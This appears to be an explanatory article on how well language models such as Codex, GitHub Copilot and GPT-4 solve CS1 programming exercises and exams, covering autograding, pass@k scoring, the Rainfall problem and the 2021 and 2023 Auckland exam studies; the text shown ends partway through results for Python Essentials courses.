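# How well language models solve introductory programming exercises, and how fast they improved

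## What is a CS1 exercise, and how is a model's answer marked?

CS1 usually means a university's first programming course, where students learn to write short programs using variables, conditionals, loops and functions. Much of their practice consists of small exercises, which are usually marked by software. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. It can attempt the same exercises, and the same software can mark its answers. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* reports that in September 2021 researchers gave two real CS1 exams to Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, and that it scored about 78% on each. The meaning of such a score depends on what the exercises require and what earns marks.

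The names CS1 and CS2 (the course after CS1, usually on data structures) come from a model curriculum published in 1978 by the ACM, a professional association for computing, but their meanings are loose. Hertz (2010), in *What Do “CS1” and “CS2” Mean?*, surveyed instructors and got 58 complete answers about CS1. The instructors agreed somewhat on the importance of control constructs, functions, and variables and expressions, but on little else that they actually taught. For about half the topics listed, they disagreed on whether the topic belonged in the course at all. A model's score on a CS1 exam therefore measures how well it does on one teacher's version of the course.

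### Why the exercises are small

For over twenty years, the CS1 course at the University of California, Riverside assigned one large program a week. In spring 2017, one section of about 80 students instead got seven small programs a week, each with a solution of 10 to 50 lines (Allen, Vahid and colleagues, 2018, *Weekly Programs in a CS1 Class*). All sections took the same exams. The section with small programs averaged 73.4% on the coding half of the midterm, against 53.6% for the others, and 75.9% against 67.2% on the coding half of the final. The small programs may not explain the whole difference, because those students could also collaborate on their programs and the midterm counted for more of their grade. Two of the paper's authors also had ties to the company that sells the marking software. Allen and Vahid (2021) report in *Concise Graphical Representations of Student Effort on Weekly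 Many Small Programs* that hundreds of CS1 classes had adopted the method.

A teacher with a large stock of small problems can also set a few for homework, draw others at random for a weekly quiz and leave the rest for practice. Nobody can mark all of that by hand, so every problem needs an autograder, software that runs the submitted code against test cases and returns a mark. Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, report writing nearly 800 such problems for one large CS1 course, whose students have submitted millions of answers. The exercises are also easy to give to a language model, because the whole task fits in a paragraph and no human has to read the answer.

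### The kinds of exercise

One small job, counting how many exam marks reach a pass mark of 50, can illustrate all the common kinds. In a code-writing exercise the student reads something like "Write a function `count_passes(marks)` that returns how many of the marks are 50 or more" and might answer:

```
def count_passes(marks):
    count = 0
    for m in marks:
        if m >= 50:
            count = count + 1
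    return count
```

For a multiple-choice question, the teacher might change `>=` to `>` and ask what the function now returns for the list `[50, 49, 80]`, offering 0, 1, 2 and 3. The answer is 1. A student who recognizes the code's apparent purpose but overlooks the `>` picks 2. *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers* (Lister, Adams and colleagues, 2004) includes a question based on this kind of mistake. The code counts the values that two short arrays share, but its loop stops before reaching the first position, so the count is 2 although the arrays have three values in common. Of the students who tried the question, 65% got it right.

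A Parsons problem supplies the lines and leaves the student to put them in order:

```
return count
if m > 50:
for m in marks:
count = count + 1
def count_passes(marks):
if m >= 50:
count = 0
```

One line here is a distractor, a block that the correct program does not need. In the one-dimensional form, the student only orders the lines. *Understanding the Effects of Using Parsons Problems to Scaffold Code Writing* (2023) also describes a two-dimensional form, in which the student must indent the lines correctly as well. Earlier studies reviewed in *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) found that distractors lengthen solving time by 14 to 50% and lower success rates.

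In an explain-in-plain-English question, the student reads a finished function and states its purpose, such as "it counts the marks that are 50 or more." A line-by-line account may be correct and still be marked wrong. Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, give the example of a one-line function that divides the sum of a list by its length. Graders in their course wanted students to say that it finds the average, and rejected answers that only described the division. Because test cases cannot mark prose directly, Smith and Zilles had GPT-4 turn each student's explanation into code and ran the tests on that code. Over 6,380 answers, the method agreed only moderately with human graders (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When it was wrong, it was usually too lenient, because a line-by-line account also yields working code.

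A small project combines several such pieces and takes a week or more. The student might write a program that reads a class's marks from a file, counts the passes, lets the user correct an entry and saves a report. Tests can check the parts, but few automated tools assess whether code is readable or easy to maintain, according to the review *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (2023).

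### From problem statement to program

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It starts from a prompt, which contains the problem statement and often the first line of the function. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) stopped Codex wherever it began a new function, because it would otherwise have gone on to write functions the problem didn't require.

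The software normally draws each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce different programs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the model puts 80% on the correct sign, `>=`, and 20% on `>`, which is odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.2 the odds become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the wrong sign almost never appears. At T = 2 the odds fall to 2 to 1, and a third of the programs contain the bug. When T is near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time.

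### One answer in the autograder

Suppose the model happens to generate the version with `>` and submits it. The autograder first loads the code, and would stop there and give no marks if it found a syntax error or a misspelt function name. It then calls the function on the first test input, perhaps `[80, 90, 20]`, and compares the result with the expected output, 2. The program passes this test and the next eight, one of which uses an empty list. It fails the tenth, `[50, 49, 80]`, because it returns 1 instead of 2. Typical feedback gives only the failed test, the expected output and the actual output. Many courses then let the student fix the code and submit again.

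Running the code is a better check than comparing its text with a reference solution, because very different programs can behave identically. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's answers on a standard measure of textual similarity and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

But a faulty program can pass every test if none of the tests exposes the fault. Without that tenth input, the faulty `count_passes` would get full marks. Challen and Nordick guard against this by planting small faults in copies of the teacher's solution, such as `<=` for `<`, and adding random inputs until the autograder catches every faulty copy. For a function that checks whether three numbers are strictly increasing, it took 21 inputs to catch nine faulty copies. Teachers who write their tests by hand rarely have such a measure of what the tests miss.

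*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which presented a large collection of programming problems for testing models, defined two scores. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test case, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten counts as a failure, just like an empty one. The test-case average is the share of tests passed on each problem, averaged over the problems, so the same program earns 0.9. A model that passed nine tests out of ten on every problem would have a strict accuracy of 0% and a test-case average of 90%.

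The argument for the softer measure was that models then passed so few problems outright that strict accuracy could hide progress. Chen and colleagues chose not to use it, but courses often give partial credit in a similar way. At Riverside, each small program earned up to ten points depending on the tests it passed. A model's strict accuracy of 90% is therefore a harder achievement than a student's 90% under this kind of marking. Codex's 78% on its exams is a third kind of score, because the researchers used the exams' own question weights and deducted the usual penalties for wrong submissions.

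### Solved first time, or solved within ten tries

Because a model's answers vary, researchers often draw many programs for each problem and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n programs, count the c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct program.

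If n = 10 and c = 3, the fraction for k = 1 is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, the share of correct programs. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is biased. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses the unbiased formula. When a study draws only one program per problem, pass@1 and strict accuracy are the same.

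With k = 10, the example scores 1.0. "Solved within ten tries" and "solved first time, three times in ten" both describe the same ten programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

The larger number applies only if there is a way to tell which program is right, and in that experiment the tests were used for this. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing without tests, using a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with a single program and 77.5% when tests were used to choose among a hundred. When the researchers instead took the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. The right k therefore depends on the course. If students may resubmit without limit and see their score at once, they can use the autograder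 to find a correct program, and pass@10 is a fair guide to what a patient student with a model could get. If they can submit only once, only pass@1 applies.

A pass@1 of 30% can come from a model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the rest, or from one that solves each problem three times in ten. With five tries per problem, the first model still solves 30%, while the second solves 83%. (The formula 1 − 0.7⁵ is correct here because the 30% is the model's true rate, not an estimate from ten programs.) Retries help only if the programs differ, so the best temperature can depend on the number of tries. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred.

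### The Rainfall problem

One exercise has a longer record with students than any other in this field, and researchers later gave it to Codex. In its best-known form, the student writes a program that reads daily rainfall figures until it meets the end marker 99999, ignores negative numbers, and prints the average of the rest. A solution in Python takes a dozen lines:

```
total = 0
count = 0
value = int(input())
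while value != 99999:
    if value >= 0:
        total = total + value
        count = count + 1
    value = int(input())
if count == 0:
    print("No valid data")
else:
    print(total / count)
```

Each part of this problem is CS1 material, and the difficulty is in combining them. The program must update two running totals together, only for valid numbers, and it needs three separate conditions: one to end the loop, one to filter the data, and one to prevent division by zero. Elliot Soloway, who devised the problem at Yale in the early 1980s, explained the difficulty in terms of plans, which are ready-made solution patterns that experienced programmers recall and combine. Beginners know few plans, so they must work out both the parts and how to fit them together.

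The early results were poor. In one of Soloway's studies, eight of 58 CS1 students (14%) solved the Rainfall Problem, as did 36% of a group in the next course. Seppälä, Ihantola and Sorva (2015) collected the published success rates in *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?* The rates ranged from none of 149 students in one exam to about half in a group of courses that taught functional programming, a style built on combining functions. At one university the rate rose from 2% to 31% between two cohorts, the second of which had explicit lessons in solution patterns. Given this variation, the claim in Runestone Academy's *Teacher Note*, written for users of an online textbook, that every study in the following 30 years had the same result is too strong. The studies also differed in wording, time limits and strictness. Some did not require students to filter out negative numbers,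 and some counted unnecessary code as an error.

Seppälä and colleagues then examined answers from three Finnish CS1 courses, where 45%, 53% and 72% of students got everything right. These students had already seen simpler averaging programs, and in two of the courses they could consult any material. They most often failed to handle the case with no valid input, which 44%, 26% and 24% missed or got wrong. Very few students in any course got the sum wrong. In the course with the best results, students had an autograder and unlimited attempts, but its tests did not cover every such corner case, and the students were not told this.

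## What did the first tests of Codex and GitHub Copilot show?

The September 2021 test of Codex covered the Rainfall problem as well as the two CS1 exams. It took place a few weeks after OpenAI opened the model to outside programmers. Finnie-Ansley, Denny and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *The Robots Are Coming*. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, a later article by many of the same people, describes that paper as the first at a computing education venue to assess how well language models write code.

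### Codex on two CS1 exams

The 23 questions came from two Python exams that CS1 students at the University of Auckland had taken under supervision in 2020. The first exam had 11 questions worth 20 marks in total, and the second had 12 worth 25. Some required simple calculations, such as adding up a series of simulated dice rolls. A harder one required a sorted list of the keys in a dictionary that have the largest value. A Python dictionary pairs keys with values, so for `{"Cai": 9, "Ana": 7, "Ben": 9}` the right answer is `["Ben", "Cai"]`. The question set was private, so it is unlikely to have been in Codex's training data.

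The researchers put each question, word for word, between the triple quotation marks that Python programmers use for descriptions of code, and had Codex continue from there. They set the temperature to 0.9, high enough for repeated requests to produce different programs. They ran each program on the test cases used to mark the students' answers and, if it failed, generated another, up to a limit of ten. A student whose submission fails can use the feedback to fix the program, but Codex received no feedback, so each attempt started from scratch.

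The researchers corrected a program by hand only when its sole fault was a trivial error in its printed output, such as a missing comma or period, reasoning that a student copying from Codex would do the same. They counted each correction as another submission.

Codex, like the students, lost 5% of a question's marks for each wrong submission. If it solved a two-mark question on the third try, it lost 10%, or 0.2 marks, for the two wrong programs and earned 1.8. At the same rate, a solution on the tenth try would still have earned 1.1.

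Codex solved 19 of the 23 questions, 10 of them on the first try. (*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) notes that this first-try rate of 43.5% ignores trivial formatting errors.) Codex scored 15.7 out of 20 on the first exam and 19.5 out of 25 on the second. When the researchers averaged the two percentages and compared the result with those of the 71 students who had completed both exams, Codex ranked 17th, just inside the top quarter.

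The marking rule favours anyone who can produce many different programs with little effort. A model that solves a question three times in ten has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of solving it within ten tries, and most successes come early enough to lose few marks. On average, counting complete failures, the model earns 87% of the marks for that question, even though any single try usually fails. Codex's 78% is therefore much closer to a score for ten tries than to a score for one.

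The students worked under the same rule, so it doesn't make the ranking unfair. On a paper exam, though, only the first program would have counted, and Codex's first program was wrong for 13 of the 23 questions. The rank is also partly luck, because at a temperature of 0.9 Codex could have scored somewhat differently on a second pass, and with only 71 students a few marks can move the rank by several places.

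### The four questions Codex failed

Two of the four unsolved questions banned certain language features. Teachers use such bans when they want students to build something the language already provides. For example, Python's `split()` cuts a sentence into a list of words. If students must find all the words that begin with a given letter without using `split()`, they have to go through the sentence one character at a time and keep track of where each word starts.

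Sorting is another case. Python can sort four numbers with one call to a built-in function, but a question on the first exam allowed only `min()` and `max()`, and ruled out lists, loops and if-statements. One solution, which few programmers would write unless told to, is to split the numbers into two pairs and find the smaller and larger number in each. The smaller of the two small numbers comes first overall, and the larger of the two large ones comes last. One more comparison gives the order of the remaining two.

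Codex often used the forbidden feature anyway, and the autograder then rejected the program even if its output was correct. Codex probably did so because OpenAI trained it on public code, which nearly always does these jobs in the ordinary way. The ordinary way would also solve the problem as stated, except for a one-sentence ban. Extra tries help little, because the programs differ in other ways but share the forbidden feature. If only one program in a hundred avoided it, ten tries would succeed less than 10% of the time.

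The other two questions required the program to print an exact pattern of text characters. Codex did worst at this kind of task when the problem statement left part of the pattern to the examples. Suppose a question asks for a triangle of a given size and shows this output for size 3:

```
  *
 **
***
```

The triangle leans to the right, but the written description doesn't include this. A program that prints the same stars against the left margin fits the description but fails every test case, because the autograder compares the output character by character. The researchers would not have corrected this by hand, because the question tests layout. A person sees the shape immediately, but Codex received it as a string of spaces, stars and line breaks and had to infer that the number of spaces falls by one on each line.

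On these exams, Codex had more trouble with unusual conditions and unstated layouts than with the loops, lists and dictionaries the course was meant to teach.

### Seven versions of the Rainfall problem

Finnie-Ansley and colleagues tested the Rainfall problem differently. They sampled 50 programs for each of seven versions of the problem statement and ran all 350 on ten test cases, with no penalties or second attempts. Each version's score was the average test-case score of its 50 programs.

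The versions differ in their requirements as well as their wording. Some supply the numbers in a list, while others have the program read them as the user types. Some do not specify what should happen if there are no valid numbers. In one version, a day with negative rainfall still counts as a day, with a rainfall of zero. For the readings 6, −3 and 3, that rule gives an average of 3, while the usual rule of ignoring negative numbers gives 4.5.

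Codex's mean score ranged from 0.19 to 0.63 across the seven versions, and its overall mean was close to one half. Because a fully correct program scores 1, at most 63% of the programs were fully correct on the version where Codex did best, and at most 19% where it did worst.

The programs did poorly on inputs with no valid values, the case that the Finnish students in the study by Seppälä and colleagues also got wrong most often. But this fault alone can hardly explain a mean of 0.19, unless most of the ten test cases had no valid values.

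Six of the seven versions had appeared in earlier research. The researchers added an unpublished one about apples so that Codex could not have seen its wording before. Codex averaged 0.54 on it, in line with its overall average. Students who worked on the same problem averaged 0.84.

Codex outscored most of the 71 students on the total of 23 exam questions, where both could resubmit and both lost marks for it. But this doesn't show that Codex was better than most students at every problem a CS1 course might set. On the apples problem, the students' average was 30 points higher than Codex's, although that comparison favored the students, because they could resubmit their programs and each of Codex's 50 programs was scored without a second try.

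Codex's single answers were worse than the work students eventually handed in, but the averages alone don't show how Codex would have done with resubmission. If 54% of its programs passed every test and the rest passed none, three tries would have found a perfect program 90% of the time, but if every program failed the same test cases, more tries would not have helped.

The older Rainfall studies offer no better comparison, because figures such as the 14% for Soloway's CS1 students count only correct programs, while Codex's average of about one half comes from more lenient scoring. Codex may well have beaten those students, but the published figures do not show by how much.

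The 350 programs also varied a good deal in length and structure, even when they came from the same prompt, which matters for software that looks for copied work. Codex mostly used the loop a teacher would expect, a `for` loop when the numbers came in a list and a `while` loop when the user typed them in.

### GitHub Copilot on 166 practice problems

Students had no easy way to use Codex until June 2022, when GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool powered by Codex, became generally available and free for students. Copilot works inside a code editor. The student types or pastes a description, Copilot shows a suggested program beside the cursor, and the student presses tab to accept it.

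The following month, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (*Conversing with Copilot*, 2022) tested the tool on all 166 Python problems from CodeCheck, a public website that automatically marks students' answers to practice problems. They pasted in each description, accepted the suggestion and ran it on the site's test cases, about five per problem. A problem counted as solved only if the program passed them all.

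If any test case failed, the researchers deleted the program, looked at what had gone wrong, and added sentences to the description. They could clarify the task or suggest a method, but only in ordinary language, and they never edited the code. Then they asked for a new suggestion, and repeated this process until the program passed or they could think of no obvious improvement to the description.

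GitHub Copilot solved 79 problems (47.6%) on the first try, close to Codex's 43.5% on the exam questions. With reworded descriptions, it solved 53 more, for a total of 132 (79.5%), but it still failed on the other 34.

| Topic | Problems | Solved at first try | Solved after rewording | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches (if-statements) | 22 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Strings | 29 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Lists | 65 | 38 | 19 | 8 |
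| Two-dimensional arrays | 50 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 166 | 79 | 53 | 34 |

GitHub Copilot solved only 18% of the branching problems on its first try but 48% of the two-dimensional array problems, even though CS1 courses teach if-statements early and two-dimensional arrays late. Thirteen of the 22 branching problems, and no others in the collection, came without the first line of a function, which normally gives the function's name and inputs. The researchers typed `def` to get Copilot started on them. The missing line may have made those problems harder, though the researchers did not test this.

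### Which rewordings helped

One problem asks for a function that takes a list of strings and a shorter string `s`, and returns the average length of the strings that contain `s`. GitHub Copilot's first program correctly counted the matching strings, but then returned this:

```
len(s) * count / len(strings)
```

For the strings "cat", "cart" and "dog" with `s` equal to "ca", the right answer is 3.5, the average of the lengths of "cat" and "cart". The program instead multiplies the length of `s` by the number of matching strings and divides by the size of the whole list, which gives 2 × 2 / 3, or about 1.33.

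Denny and colleagues then added three instructions to the description: count the strings that contain `s`, add up their lengths, and divide the total by the count. The next program followed these steps and passed.

Additions like this one, which resembled pseudocode (a program's steps written in ordinary language), tended to work best. Another problem was to shift each row of a table one place to the right, inserting a 0 on the left and dropping the last value. GitHub Copilot kept moving the last value to the front instead. It produced a correct program once the description included instructions to remove the last value from each row and then insert a 0 at the start. A third problem was to move all the negative numbers in a list to the front without otherwise changing the order. Copilot's first program swapped only one negative number with one positive number. It solved the problem after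 the researchers suggested making two separate lists and joining them.

In all three cases the person supplied the plan and the tool turned it into Python. For the string problem, the plan was to keep a count and a total and divide at the end. This is also the core of the Rainfall problem, and Soloway found this kind of thing hard for beginners. A student who can write the three instructions has already done much of what the exercise was meant to practice. Experienced teachers did the rewording, and the study included no students, so the 79.5% is best read as what GitHub Copilot could do with help from someone who already knew how to solve the problem. A beginner might have got noticeably less out of it.

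Some of the rewording fixed errors in the exercises, so a few of the 87 first-try failures reflect badly written problems. One description asked for a list of length `n`, but the test cases required a list `n` times as long as the sequence to be repeated. A student who took the description literally would have failed too. Adding a short sentence was enough for GitHub Copilot to produce the required list.

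The study also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new wording. GitHub Copilot does not always give the same answer twice, and the researchers noticed different suggestions when they returned to some problems weeks later. They did not try the original descriptions again for comparison. On the exam questions, Codex had gone from 10 solved to 19 through more attempts with the same wording, solving 9 of the 13 questions it had first got wrong. With rewording, Copilot solved 53 of the 87 problems it had first failed, a slightly smaller share. The problems and the tools differ, so the two shares are only roughly comparable, but Copilot might have solved some of the 53 on a second request with the original wording. The individual examples are better evidence for rewording than the total, because in them the new program follows the added instructions step by step.

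Some of the programs that passed were not fully correct. The program for average string length divides by zero if no string contains `s`, as Codex's Rainfall programs did when there was no valid input. It passed because the CodeCheck description does not say what should happen in that case and no test case covers it. The program that separates negative from positive numbers puts 0 among the positives, and no test case covers that either.

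### The 34 problems that stayed unsolved

One of the three researchers, who had not taken part in the rewording, looked for a likely cause of failure in each of the 34 remaining problems. These causes are one person's judgment, and the paper presents them only as possibilities.

The descriptions of 15 problems each relied on one of six ideas without explaining it, such as swapping the neighbors of an element, finding the center of a two-dimensional array, or halving a string of odd length. GitHub Copilot failed every problem in the collection that involved any of the six. One of these problems asks for a string with each of its halves doubled, so that "Java" becomes "JaJavava". If the length is odd, the middle letter belongs to the first half, so "Hello" becomes "HelHellolo". A string shorter than two characters stays the same. Each rule is easy to follow, but the combination is arbitrary,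 and Copilot's training data is unlikely to have included many programs like this.

Another 11 descriptions had probably become too long. One problem asks for the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on, up to `n` repeated `n` times. The researchers added four lines explaining how the list begins, continues and ends, and GitHub Copilot still failed, although it had solved a similar problem with one short hint. Chen and colleagues had already found that Codex's success rate falls exponentially as a description chains more steps together. Rewording can therefore only help so much, because explaining an unfamiliar idea lengthens the description, which makes the model more likely to fail.

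In four more cases, the researcher's own solution needed code that the description didn't call for, such as special treatment of a table with only one row. The last four descriptions were ambiguous. One asked for the diagonals of a square table to be reversed, which can mean swapping values between the two diagonals or reversing the order of the values within each one. The results on these eight problems reflect how carefully the exercises were written more than how well GitHub Copilot could program.

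### Codex on exams for the next course

In a follow-up study, *My AI Wants to Know If This Will Be on the Exam* (2023), Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex exam questions from CS2, where students usually learn about data structures such as trees and queues. Codex again placed in the top 25% of students. In a 2024 blog post, *Generative AI in Computing Education*, Becker and Mac Namee write that it did almost as well as on the CS1 exams. Becker co-wrote both Codex studies.

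Codex's rank in the second course (CS2) is mostly further evidence about short introductory exercises, because few of the exam questions covered more advanced material. Two experienced instructors later sorted the questions by content, working separately, and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94). They judged 83.3% to be suitable for an introductory course. Only 9.3% involved object-oriented classes, and 7.4% involved data structures or more complex algorithms. Nearly all were small exercises, and few needed more than one function. If the questions carried roughly equal marks, Codex could have failed every one that belonged specifically to CS2 and still scored above 80%.

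## How did newer models do on the same exam two years later?

In July 2023, less than two years after the Codex test, a working group of 15 computing education researchers repeated it with newer models. OpenAI had by then retired Codex in favor of its chat models. The group, which reported its results in *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Denny and colleagues, 2023), used the same 23 exam questions, the same seven versions of the Rainfall problem and the same test cases. Two members, Denny and Becker, had also worked on the Codex study, so the replication was not fully independent. But software did most of the marking, so the researchers had little to judge except what counted as a trivial error.

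They chose GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo (GPT-3.5 for short) and GitHub Copilot. GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time and ran the paid version of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022. GPT-3.5 ran the free version, which many students were likely to use.

For the exam questions, the researchers followed the Codex procedure. They again allowed at most ten programs per question and corrected trivial errors in printed output by hand. They kept the temperature at 0.9 for the two GPT models.

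The researchers tested GitHub Copilot slightly differently, by pasting the question into an empty file and accepting the first suggestion. In the rare cases where none appeared, they typed `def`. Copilot's programs varied less from one try to the next than the GPT models' programs did, possibly because it ran at a lower temperature. This smaller variation probably made ten tries less helpful for Copilot.

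### The marks

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each solved 22 of the 23 questions and GitHub Copilot solved 20, compared with 19 for Codex two years earlier. Prather and colleagues list the submission on which each model solved each question, but not the resulting marks. The 2023 marks in this table are a new calculation from that list, using the original question weights and the 5% deduction for each wrong submission or correction.

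| Model | Questions solved | Solved by first program | First exam (of 20) | Second exam (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 2021 | 19 | 10 | 15.7 (78.5%) | 19.5 (78.0%) |
| GitHub Copilot, 2023 | 20 | 18 | 16.85 (84.3%) | 23.4 (93.6%) |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 22 | 19 | 19.7 (98.5%) | 23.45 (93.8%) |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 22 | 20 | 19.65 (98.3%) | 23.85 (95.4%) |

GPT-4 solved all 11 questions on the first exam but lost 0.35 marks along the way. Three of its programs needed a formatting correction, and it took three tries to sort four numbers using only `min()` and `max()`. On the second exam, it lost one mark for the question it failed and 0.15 marks for one correction and one wrong program.

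The column for first programs leaves out trivial formatting errors for all the models. Codex's first program was right for 43% of the questions and GPT-4's for 87%. The marks could not rise nearly as much, because Codex had already reached 78% with ten tries and small deductions.

Many of the remaining faults were in punctuation. One of GPT-3.5's programs, for example, printed a sentence without the final period that the tests required. If nobody had corrected such errors, the first programs from GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot would each have passed on 16 questions, and those from GPT-3.5 on 14. A student who can run the code and compare its output with the example in the question can fix an error like this in seconds, so the count that includes corrected programs is the better guide to what a student could get from these tools.

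These figures measure only whether the programs pass tests. The researchers did not assess whether the code was well written, or whether it used only what a beginner would have learned by the time of the exam.

### An exam too easy to separate the models

Across the two exams, GPT-4 earned 43.5 of the 45 marks and GPT-3.5 earned 43.15, a gap smaller than the value of any single question. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on the first exam, mainly because its first program for the sorting question was correct. Each model took the exam only once, and at a temperature of 0.9 a second run could easily have reversed the order.

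However, the same researchers found GPT-4 well ahead on the harder problems in the APPS collection. The CS1 exams were too easy to show this difference in ability, since both models could do nearly everything in them. For a student with exercises like these, the free version of ChatGPT was about as useful as the paid one.

*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* reports slightly different marks for GPT-4, 99.5% on the first exam and 94.4% on the second. GPT-4 would get 99.5% on the first exam if formatting corrections weren't penalized, but it would then get about 96% on the second. The published 94.4% therefore doesn't match the list of submissions, with or without the penalties. The discrepancy hardly matters for the overall result, because GPT-4's average over the two exams is about 97% either way. According to the article, only three of the 71 students did better, whereas Codex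 had ranked 17th. GPT-3.5 averaged about 96% and would probably have finished close behind GPT-4.

Most published research at the time described weaker models. In the papers Prather and colleagues had collected by May 2023, Codex was still the most used model, and only one paper used GPT-4. A teacher who relied on that literature would have had a badly outdated idea of what students could get from a chatbot.

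The working group released the exam questions and test cases, so anyone can try them on a newer model. Nobody seems to have published a later rerun of the full set. GPT-4 missed only 1.5 of the 45 marks, so a rerun could show only a small improvement. Any model trained since the release may also have seen the questions.

### The exam questions that models still failed

None of the three models solved the last question on the second exam, which asked for a function that draws a bar chart out of text characters. The function receives a dictionary, and the values in it determine the shape of the chart. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the bars are vertical and the dictionary is `{"a": 3, "b": 1, "c": 2}`. The output might be:

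```
*
*   *
* * *
a b c
```

A program prints from top to bottom, one line at a time, so it cannot draw the bars for `a`, `b` and `c` one after another. It has to start at the height of the tallest bar and work down, checking on each line which bars reach that high and printing spaces for the others. Many of GitHub Copilot's programs for this question were incomplete and did not run. Many of those that ran printed the same chart whatever the dictionary contained.

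Exact patterns of characters were a known weakness, because Codex had failed two questions that required them. This weakness barely lowered the newer models' scores, since the bar chart was worth only one of the exam's 25 marks. A model that solved everything else on the first try would still have scored 96%.

GitHub Copilot also failed two questions on the first exam, worth three marks in total, which is why it scored about ten points lower there than on the second. One question asked for all the words in a sentence that begin with a given letter, and stated that the sentence would end with a period. For the sentence "The cat can climb." and the letter c, the program should print "cat", "can" and "climb". GitHub Copilot's programs left the period attached to the last word and printed "climb." instead. The researchers did not treat this as a trivial formatting error. To fix it, a student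 would have to notice that the program never removes the period and then add code to do so.

The other was the sorting question, which banned lists, loops and if-statements. Codex had often used forbidden features on questions of this kind. GitHub Copilot avoided them, but all ten of its programs had logic errors. Both GPT models found a correct solution within the rules.

### The Rainfall problem again

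GPT-4 solved all seven versions of the Rainfall problem, GPT-3.5 solved six, and GitHub Copilot solved four. GPT-4's first program had the right logic every time, although six of the seven needed a formatting correction. GitHub Copilot needed all ten tries to solve one of its four. The version about apples was the only one that all three models solved with their first program and no correction.

GPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot both failed the version of the rainfall problem by a researcher named Simon, in which a day with negative rainfall counts as a day with no rain. All ten of GPT-3.5's programs left such days out of the average, as did GitHub Copilot's. Other versions of the problem usually leave them out, and that rule was probably the most common one in the models' training data. The problem statement gives the unusual rule in a single sentence, and only GPT-4's program followed it. This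 was the only one of the 30 problems that GPT-4 solved and GPT-3.5 did not.

GitHub Copilot's other two failures came from empty lists. In Python, a program that computes `total / count` crashes when there are no values to count, and none of Copilot's programs for these two versions guarded against that. Codex's programs had also done badly with no valid input, as had between a quarter and almost half of the Finnish students. The failures are partly explained by problem statements, some of which do not specify the expected output for an empty list, although a crash is wrong under any reasonable interpretation.

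*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* describes the replication as run under identical conditions. That is fair for the exam questions but not for the Rainfall problem. In 2023 Prather and colleagues used the exam procedure for Rainfall too, recording whether any of up to ten tries succeeded instead of averaging the test scores of 50 programs, as had been done for Codex. GPT-4's seven out of seven is therefore a best-of-ten result, while Codex's one half is the average quality of a single program.

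The averages don't show how many of Codex's programs were perfect, so under the 2023 rules it might have solved anywhere from none to all of the seven versions. GPT-4's first programs allow a somewhat fairer comparison. Codex's overall average was about one half, so at most about half of its programs can have been fully correct. If GPT-4 had been no better than that, the chance of seven correct first programs in a row would have been less than 1%. GPT-4 was therefore very probably better at this problem too, but by how much is unclear, because six of its seven programs passed only after a person had corrected their output. If Codex's 350 programs did not get the same help, part of the gap between the two models comes from punctuation errors that were corrected only for GPT-4.

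## Could a model pass a whole introductory course?

The Auckland exams tested only code writing. Most courses also test whether students can read code, and many set projects that take several days. In *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave three generations of OpenAI's models 530 multiple-choice questions from three Python courses that were running at the time. They also gave the two newer models 69 coding activities from one of the courses.

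Python Essentials 1 takes students from no programming knowledge to functions and dictionaries, much like a typical CS1 course. Python Essentials 2 continues with files, modules and object-oriented programming. Both use only multiple-choice questions. Practical Programming with Python also starts from the basics, but eight projects make up about 80% of the mark.

The researchers tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the newly released GPT-4. This GPT-3.5 was a text-completion model from around the time of ChatGPT's release, not the chat version that the working group later ran on the Auckland exams. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and asked each multiple-choice question once. If a question had several right options, a partly right answer earned no marks.

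### At least 70% on every test

Each Python Essentials course has a test for each of its four units and a summary test at the end. To pass, a student must score at least 70% on each of the five tests.

| Course | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python Essentials 1, test total | 29.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% |
| Python Essentials 1, tests passed | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Python Essentials 2, test total | 31.1% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
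| Python Essentials 2, tests passed | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

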